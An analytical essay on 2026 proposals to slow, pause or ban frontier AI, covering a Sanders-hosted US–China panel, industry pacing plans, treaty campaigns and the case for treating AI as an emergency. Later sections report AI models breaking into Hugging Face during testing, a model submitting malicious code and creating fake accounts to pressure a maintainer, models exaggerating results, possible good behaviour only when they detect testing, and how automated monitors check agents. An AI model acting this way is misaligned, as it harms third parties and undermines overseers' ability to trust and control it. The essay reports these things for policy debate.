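Xue also objected to the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries are in a race. He said that most leading AI companies are now American or Chinese, but that a disruptive invention could produce leading companies elsewhere, and that the real competition is to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. The possibility of new rivals is a reason for the US and China to be less fixated on each other. It is also a problem for a treaty between only the two, since a company in another country could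 take the lead while they held back.

Finally, Xue wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. He called it frightening that a few countries and companies might have the most powerful tools while everyone else had nothing.

Safe zones are easier for governments to accept than a halt because they don't limit the rivalry between the two countries. A halt would have to stop the training runs through which their companies compete. Working together on safety might give governments the tools and confidence to agree on a halt later, but it might also let them claim to be dealing with the danger while their companies carry on as before.

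### Whether the Chinese speakers asked for a halt

Neither Chinese speaker called for a treaty or asked governments to halt frontier AI. Zeng came closest when he summarised the superintelligence statement as "we should stop superintelligence". He said that scientists have no practical way to keep such a system safe and that the world is not ready for it. Later he said, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI", and that the current design was the problem. So he opposed building superintelligence for now but did not ask companies to stop improving their models.

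Zeng also said that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed concrete, technically feasible measures. His clearest example was that nobody should let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. This red line would restrict one use of AI without slowing its development.

Xue asked only for cooperation. If he did back the superintelligence statement, as Zeng said, he supports a stricter policy than the one he described to Sanders. As chair of a national expert committee, he may find it easier to sign a global letter than to tell a US senator what both governments should forbid.

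Krueger was much blunter, saying that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would be insane to accept and that "we absolutely need to stop it". He complained that the US government had never proposed this to China. He thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of will, caused by a lack of awareness. He did not say at the meeting which systems governments should stop or for how long, and he also spoke of slowing down to get more time.

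Tegmark proposed domestic laws requiring AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug companies and carmakers must. He joked that the United States regulates sandwiches more strictly than AI. A strict standard would keep superintelligence off the market until its maker could show that people could control it, but would not necessarily stop a company from building it and using it internally.

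The institute's news report calls the event a "joint warning", which fairly describes what the speakers said about the danger. All four also thought that governments were doing too little and that the United States and China should work together, but they did not make a joint proposal.

### Objections to the Chinese speakers

Criticism began before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for asking foreigners to advise Americans on AI rules. He wrote that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", and that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

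Fox News stressed the speakers' government ties. Tsinghua receives state funding, and China's science ministry backs the committee that Xue chairs. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Fox that Sanders's concerns were overstated but deserved respect, and that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and had stopped its founders from leaving the country. He saw no reason to give China a say in how America handles AI when China was shutting out American companies.

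Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. He also told journalists that competition with China does not rule out cooperation to make AI safe, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

The critics were right about the official connections. Sanders mentioned the committee himself when he introduced the two men. Those connections are a good reason to be sceptical of Xue's favourable account of Chinese regulation, but they also make him more worth hearing, as with the Chinese participants in IDAIS.

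Bessent's complaint about global standards does not match what the speakers said. Xue described Chinese rules because Sanders asked about them, and did not suggest that the United States adopt them. The Washington Post made a similar mistake in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which said the two academics had argued for involving the United Nations. In the transcript, Xue mentions UN bodies as examples of efforts that have not worked well enough, and Zeng says only that he once briefed the Security Council.

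Stoll quotes a more substantial worry from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Sacks argued that the biggest danger from AI is the one in George Orwell's *1984*, and that people concerned with AI safety will bring it about because their solutions always give governments more control. The panel did not address this. Sanders warned in his opening remarks that AI could analyse every email and phone call, but he never asked the Chinese speakers about surveillance by their own state.

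Some people who take AI risk seriously were also wary. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to persuade conservatives that safety matters. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, he said the US government must talk to China about AI from "a position of strength". He was objecting to Sanders' approach rather than to talks themselves.

Bessent held a similar view. On 14 May he said that US and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead. He did not object to discussing AI safety with China as long as the US government conducted the talks.

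### From the panel to the demand for a treaty

Sanders and Tegmark both drew on nuclear arms control at the meeting. Tegmark argued that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other but shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war. He expected Washington and Beijing to discover a similar interest in preventing superintelligence, because governments do not want to be overthrown, by machines or anyone else. He acknowledged that this would happen only once security officials in both countries understood that whoever won the race would lose control. Many of them may still believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

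Conservatives make their own comparison to the Cold War. In a column quoted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing*, Butler recalls Henry Wallace, a former US vice-president who opposed confrontation with the Soviet Union and hoped the two systems would gradually become more alike. Butler finds nothing about AI scarier than letting a totalitarian rival shape it. But Reagan's record complicates this argument, because he confronted the Soviet Union and also signed an arms treaty with it.

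On 11 May, three days before Bessent's remarks, Sanders, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, asked Trump and Xi for three things:

- to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines for dangerous AI behaviour;
- to ensure that AI models are safe and effective;
- to make progress "towards a treaty to ban superintelligence", which he defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human that can operate independently beyond human control.

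He again cited Reagan and Gorbachev. The first request is close to Xue's safe zones and to what IDAIS had proposed, but the third goes beyond anything the Chinese speakers had asked for.

This statement is the best evidence that the panel had some influence, because it begins with the meeting. Sanders wrote that he welcomed the talks because the scientists had warned him how unprepared the world was. His demand had also become more specific, from a treaty to regulate AI on 29 April to one banning superintelligence 12 days later. Tegmark and Zeng may have persuaded him, since both had argued against building it, but he could also have taken the idea from the superintelligence letter, which had been public for six months.

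Sanders was worried about AI well before the panel met. He had warned in his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that AI might kill "maybe the human race", and in March he had introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The meeting gave him expert support for a position he largely held already.

There is no sign that the panel put AI on the summit's agenda. During the meeting, Sanders said he had read the previous week that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety. The summit also dealt with a narrower problem. Bessent described a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, and Lawder's report links the talks to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious software vulnerabilities.

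Sanders gave other reasons for his later demands. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, citing models that had escaped their companies' control, the use of AI to create new viruses, and the appeal by the companies' own employees for a way to pause. He did not mention the April panel. On 3 September, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, he referred to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

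By mid-September, Sanders wanted more from a treaty than he had in May. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported the new call on 14 September. Six days later, Sanders (2026) posted that Trump must negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development as well as ban superintelligence. The summer's security incidents are a likelier explanation for the added pause than the April meeting, since Sanders had cited them when he asked the companies to stop.

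In April, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. On 18 September, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced a wider appeal. The panel may have made it easier for Democrats to take this position, but the summit and the summer's incidents had also happened by then. Sanders invited Tegmark again for a private briefing of senators on 16 September, along with Hinton and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he did not repeat the panel's format. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names no Chinese speaker.

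## Calls in 2026 to slow or stop AI development

Sanders was one of several people who asked governments to slow or stop AI development in the second half of 2026. Employees of the AI companies asked only for the means to slow down later, while David Krueger wanted all frontier development to stop immediately. The table lists the main proposals roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Who is asking | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
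|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees (July) | Nothing yet | Not applicable | The US government and others would build the tools |
| Dario Amodei (September, November) | Models whose safety lags behind their abilities | Until the safety work catches up | Companies at first, then governments by law |
| Future of Life Institute (September) | The most dangerous capabilities, and unlicensed development | No end date | Each country separately |
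| ControlAI (all year) | Superintelligence | Permanently | Governments, under a treaty |
| Sanders and Casar (September) | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until a regulator has rules | A new US department |
| Krueger (September) | All frontier AI development | Indefinitely | Governments, under an international agreement |

### The employees' letter

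On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society might then "need the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since suggested that the United States could begin by using its official AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

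The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they did not have to believe it was time to slow down or agree on how bad the danger was.

The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought governments might soon want an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any stop. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want to prepare for a slowdown, but not that they want one now.

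Most employees did not sign. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too soft. It opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares wrote that experts actually disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" would help against a rapidly self-improving AI. Mowshowitz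 accepts that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for having changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident in July. He proposed three steps:

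1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

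Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align each one and add safeguards, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have dangerous behavior to study. He believes another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

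Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, supported him publicly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in a slowdown that preserves the companies' relative positions. Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments, but in September the only step in force was a promise by his own company.

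*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moved further towards regulation. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the law would also block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. This rule resembles what the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice. It would stop a company's next model if the company could not meet the standard, although Amodei does not call this a halt.

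The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes a much slower pace. Its July plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported.

### Anthropic's training delay

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

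*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that people should not judge Anthropic on the delay alone, since it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that investors did not expect these measures to cost the company much.

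The delay binds only Anthropic, so its rivals can keep training their own models. It will therefore probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, though six weeks may help Anthropic secure the weights.

Longer waiting periods could slow AI development more. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

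The effect is modest because research does not stop during the wait. After a company trains a new model, its researchers have to keep using the previous one for 60 days, but the previous one is only slightly worse, so the company loses only the difference between the two. These losses add up because the company has to wait again after each new model, which is presumably why a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 14 days. These figures depend on a forecasting model that could be badly wrong, but if they are even roughly right, the waiting period would provide much less than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

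### Campaigns to prohibit the most dangerous AI

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to act without waiting for the companies. On 24 September its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, demanded that every country immediately do four things:

- license AI companies, both before they develop a system and before they release it, and only if they guarantee that it is controllable and safe;
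- hold companies liable for harm, and make executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement;
- shut companies out of the national market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A country could adopt these measures without a treaty, and the threat of losing customers would also put some pressure on foreign companies. The licences could turn out to be the strictest part. If no developer can guarantee before training that a frontier model will be safe, a regulator who took the rule literally would never grant a licence, which would amount to a moratorium. The halt on recursive self-improvement raises the same difficulty as the Beijing red line on self-improvement, because AI already helps with much of the companies' research.

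ControlAI, Miotti's group, campaigns for a treaty that would ban only superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals the danger without causing a catastrophe.

His organisation, ControlAI, tries to win over legislators one at a time. In Canada, it has persuaded Conservative and independent MPs to back a statement on superintelligence, along with at least seven senators and Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister. The Bloc Québécois MP Martin Champoux signed on behalf of his party's MPs. The campaign wants Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would ban superintelligence internationally.

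Support from several parties makes the idea harder to dismiss as partisan. But the legislators have not committed to any particular law, and Canada cannot stop the American and Chinese companies that lead the field. Krueger has also endorsed the Canadian campaign, although it asks for much less than he does. He evidently considers a ban on superintelligence compatible with a moratorium.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

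Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to put both a ban and a pause into American law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, which Sanders's office then described as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that the bill would make them keep those promises.

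Sanders and Casar presented the bill more fully on 23 September, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported.

The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

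The first test is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it could ban a system that only equalled people, and only in many areas. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If he was right, the bill might ban a product already on sale. The 3 September announcement had described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", a stricter test that would cover fewer systems.

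The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already found models deceiving people in tests, so this clause could also affect existing AI unless the final text sets a high threshold.

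Under the pause, companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Casar said that this would not stop all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would be temporary but has no fixed length. It could easily last years, because Congress would have to fund the regulator, which would then have to hire experts and write its rules.

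The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would send it their plans before developing a model and would need its approval before releasing one to the public. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

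A company that broke or tried to get round the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

**International agreements.** The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Krueger himself thinks that a pause by the United States alone would not last, which supports their objection.

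The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it, so it was at the very start of the legislative process. To become law, it would have to pass both chambers and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he is very unlikely to sign it. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

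Common Dreams reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar made their announcement. This milder proposal would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". He had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi three weeks earlier, so he was not against binding limits in general.

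### Krueger's moratorium

Krueger and his nonprofit, Evitable, go further than Sanders and Casar: they want every country to stop frontier development, without the stop ending automatically once a regulator has written its rules. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," Krueger told Vennavally-Rao. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

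Krueger calls for a moratorium, and Miotti and Sanders call for a treaty to ban superintelligence. Campaigners do not generally use the term "emergency treaty", but it fits Krueger's demand best because he wants an immediate international stop.

### Whether pacing is enough

Krueger called Amodei's proposal and others like it "very, very welcome" but thought they did not go far or fast enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström explained the complaint by analogy with driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog too thick to see the edge. He wrote in September that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only sensible thing to do was stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If it took six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach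 a dangerous level, he reasoned, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days.

The analogy assumes that developers cannot tell how close they are to the edge. Amodei's testing and embedded evaluators are meant to help them tell, but even careful evaluators could miss a dangerous ability if a model detects that it is being tested.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that a slowdown within the United States could last long enough. He thinks it will take many years to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American slowdown of a year or two would therefore use up the whole lead unless China also slowed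 down or export controls held it back. Amodei also wants to tighten controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. The company tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". But a company has to build ever more powerful AI to stay ahead, which pushes its rivals to go faster. If Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the strategy speeds up the race without improving safety enough to make up for it.

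### Why supporters of pacing reject a halt

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that China also observed. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to show that China would agree and that the United States could detect cheating.

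Amodei also thinks a halt would be harmful because it would delay AI's benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of each year of delay. Aguirre replies that people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases without joining the race to superintelligence. Neither can show how much medical progress would depend on the most general and powerful models.

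Finally, Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what makes AI safe or unsafe. Supporters of a halt could argue that, with so much left to learn from existing models, researchers could spend years studying them before anyone trained a stronger one. Amodei might answer that stronger models will go wrong in new ways, but that would also make it less clear that what researchers learn now will keep the next models safe.

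Some people at the companies fear that a halt would never end. The OpenAI employee who signed the July letter while opposing a stop promised to fight any permanent pause, and worried that a bureaucracy would keep setting conditions nobody could meet. This objection applies more to an indefinite moratorium like Krueger's than to the Sanders–Casar pause, which would end once the new department had its rules.

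Lifland's own proposal combines a halt with pacing. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The plan would give negotiators a chance that pacing at home does not, but with a lead of 6 to 12 months at most, the United States could not pause for long before deciding whether the talks had failed.

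## The argument that AI is an emergency

Supporters of a halt have to explain why governments should act before anyone has proved that AI will escape human control. Krueger, Sanders and Miotti have each given parts of the answer. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that much more capable systems will stay under human control.
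3. Nobody can tell in advance at what point AI becomes dangerous.
4. If people lost control, they could not undo the harm.
5. Governments make ordinary policy more slowly than companies improve the technology.

Therefore governments should act now, before they have proof.

Supporters also assume, usually without saying so, that acting now would reduce the danger enough to justify the drawbacks. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject a halt because they thought it would not work.

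### How fast AI is improving

The most useful evidence concerns automated AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development would also improve faster at everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the first results. Anthropic rated its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI leads the work, which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did no part of it fully autonomously.

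Claude also produced the ratings. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. If the grader was lenient, the 26 per cent figure is too high, but the rise since February would still be large if it was equally lenient in both months.

OpenAI reports similar progress. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from a November report by OpenAI. In October, agents completed without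 help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to the work. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

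The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

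*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives reason to doubt such an early date. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

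These results are compatible with the companies' figures. AI seems to be good at research that people have already specified but still poor at coming up with new methods. This supports the premise that capabilities are rising fast, since a company can make progress just by running more experiments, but it does not show that AI will replace the best researchers next year.

### Whether people can keep control

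In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, during security testing. In a cybersecurity test that month by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says this caused no harm. It then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

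The model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, which suggests that it did not attack because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". A more capable model would not necessarily do better, because this one seems to have understood the harm and gone ahead anyway.

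The incidents show that developers cannot reliably make current models behave as they want, and developers plan to train much stronger models by broadly similar methods. The incidents are weaker evidence of how the stronger models would behave. The institute ran its test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result is a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same. People regained control each time, and none of the incidents comes close to loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict sense.

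More capable models could behave better or worse. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which may mean Anthropic's training is improving. However, a more capable model that did misbehave would be harder to catch and stop.

Anthropic's figures show that its supervision already relies heavily on automation. One system checks what AI agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. According to IT之家, it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 20,000 actions. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and only the 50 or so most serious go to a person. People see too few cases to be sure whether the low rate of blocked actions means that Claude rarely tries anything dangerous or that the system misses some of what it tries.

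It is hard to deny that nobody can yet ensure control of much more capable AI systems, and many of the people building AI agree. Common Dreams reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He considers current models low-risk. The dispute between Amodei and Krueger is about what to do until control can be ensured.

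### Whether anyone would see the danger coming

Nobody knows which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, so a company might build such a system without realising it. Tests may not reveal the problem either. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The models may be better behaved in general, or they may behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

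Developers do have some warning signs. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from 26 to 80 per cent, the company would know that it was close to automating its own work. But like the driver in Häggström's fog, who knows the car's speed but not the distance to the edge, it would still not know whether the danger began at 50 per cent or 95, or had nothing to do with the percentage.

Supporters of a halt do not always keep to the premise that nobody can see where the danger begins. In the letter he sent to three AI companies in August, Sanders wrote that capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", Common Dreams reported. If the premise is true, he cannot know that. He could more easily defend the claim that the threshold might be close.

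### Whether the harm would be permanent

Human extinction could not be undone, but less extreme failures might be reversible. Engineers could probably remove a rogue system that had copied itself onto a few hundred servers, although it would be expensive. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reports on an earlier letter whose signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, thought humans could permanently lose control of autonomous AI. This would require a system that could resist every attempt to shut it down, so the argument depends on how capable AI will become.

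Governments have a reason to act early when harm could be permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice cannot be undone and people expect to learn more, it is worth giving up some benefit to keep the other choice open. Governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot reverse an extinction.

How much they should pay depends on how far a halt would reduce the danger:

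a halt is worthwhile if (reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe) > cost of the halt

The argument for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which may be much less than the whole risk. That reduction depends heavily on how people use the time. Suppose Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is right. If companies stopped for a year, learned nothing and then carried on as before, the risk would still be about 10 per cent and the halt would only have postponed it. If researchers used the year to cut the risk to 8 per cent, they would save more than 160 million lives on average, out of a world population of just over 8 billion.

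The formula can also justify too much. If the harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance would seem to warrant almost any sacrifice, and governments could never do anything that someone feared might end the world. They therefore need some evidence that the risk is more than a bare possibility. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, but the July incidents at least show that models can get out of control in practice.

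### Whether governments are too slow

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost none to a quarter in six months.

The United States has done less. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams in September that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law, no mandatory safety standards for AI companies and no agency able to investigate serious incidents. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology, whose top priority was a bill about college sports, had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months.

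Governments act much faster when they agree that they must. On 24 February 2020, the White House asked Congress for money to fight the coronavirus, and the president signed an $8.3 billion package eleven days later. Congress's slowness on AI therefore comes as much from disagreement as from procedure. But legislators could see people dying of the virus, whereas supporters of a halt want them to act just as quickly on AI without waiting for deaths. Negotiating a treaty would usually take longer than passing a law.

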